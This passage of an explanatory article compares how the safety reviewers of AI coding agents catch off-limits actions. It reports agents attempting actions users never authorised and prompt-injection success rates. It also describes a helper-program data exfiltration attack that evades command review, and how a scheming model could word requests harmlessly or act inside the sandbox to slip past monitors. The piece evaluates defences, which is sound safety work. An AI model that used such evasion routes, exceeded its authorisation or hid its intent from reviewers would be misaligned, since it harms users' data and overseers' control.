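| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
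| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because the reviewers didn't always give the same answer twice. Over three rounds, Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and then 16 of the same 24 actions.

Using a stronger model didn't help. Codex's reviewer missed 82 of 84 actions, up from 77. Claude Code's reviewer blocked many more actions, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

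The best result came from giving the limits to the agent itself. In 384 new runs with an added sentence stating those limits, none of the three agents attempted an off-limits action. Anna could ask the agent to delete only the exports from 2024 that she created on the staging server, instead of asking it to "clean up the old exports". But her sentence might leave out limits that the researchers included, because they wrote theirs from the answer key.

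Codex's remaining mistakes point to a flaw in how it weighs its findings. It sometimes approves an action even though it found that the user hadn't allowed it. Codex rates both how far the user has authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 off-limits actions a low rating for authorisation. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible.

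Given these results, OpenAI's snapshot could mean that Auto-review missed very few bad requests or many. If all seven denials were correct, it probably missed about one bad request at a 90% catch rate, but about 90 at a 7% rate, which is what Codex's reviewer managed on ambiguous requests. Ordinary work contains both obvious dangers and vague instructions, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the proportion.

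### Attackers, and models that hide their intent

Everyone in the 128 scenarios meant well. To test deliberate attacks, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Most of that difference comes from the models, not their reviewers. Without a reviewer, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The rate for Sol without Auto-review was 19.03%, and Auto-review prevented roughly two-thirds of those attacks. Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

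Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, looked for attacks that would get past the classifier. It inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and showed Anthropic which ones had worked. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the user's repository and data, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks included some that Anthropic had never seen, which suggests that the improvement was not limited to known attacks.

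Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The agent follows a package's instructions to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper sends the user's data to the attacker. Nothing in the command's text distinguishes it from an ordinary setup step.

A scheming model, one that pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own aims, would be even harder to catch. Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be understood as a mechanism for protecting against model scheming", because such a model could word its request to look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions. They recommend additional defences, such as monitoring the model's private reasoning.

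Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive that reasoning either, which Anthropic argues can be an advantage. If a model hides its purpose and then tries to delete a production database, the classifier can still block the deletion because it evaluates the action, not the explanation. That wouldn't help against a harmful edit to the project's own code, which auto mode normally allows without review.
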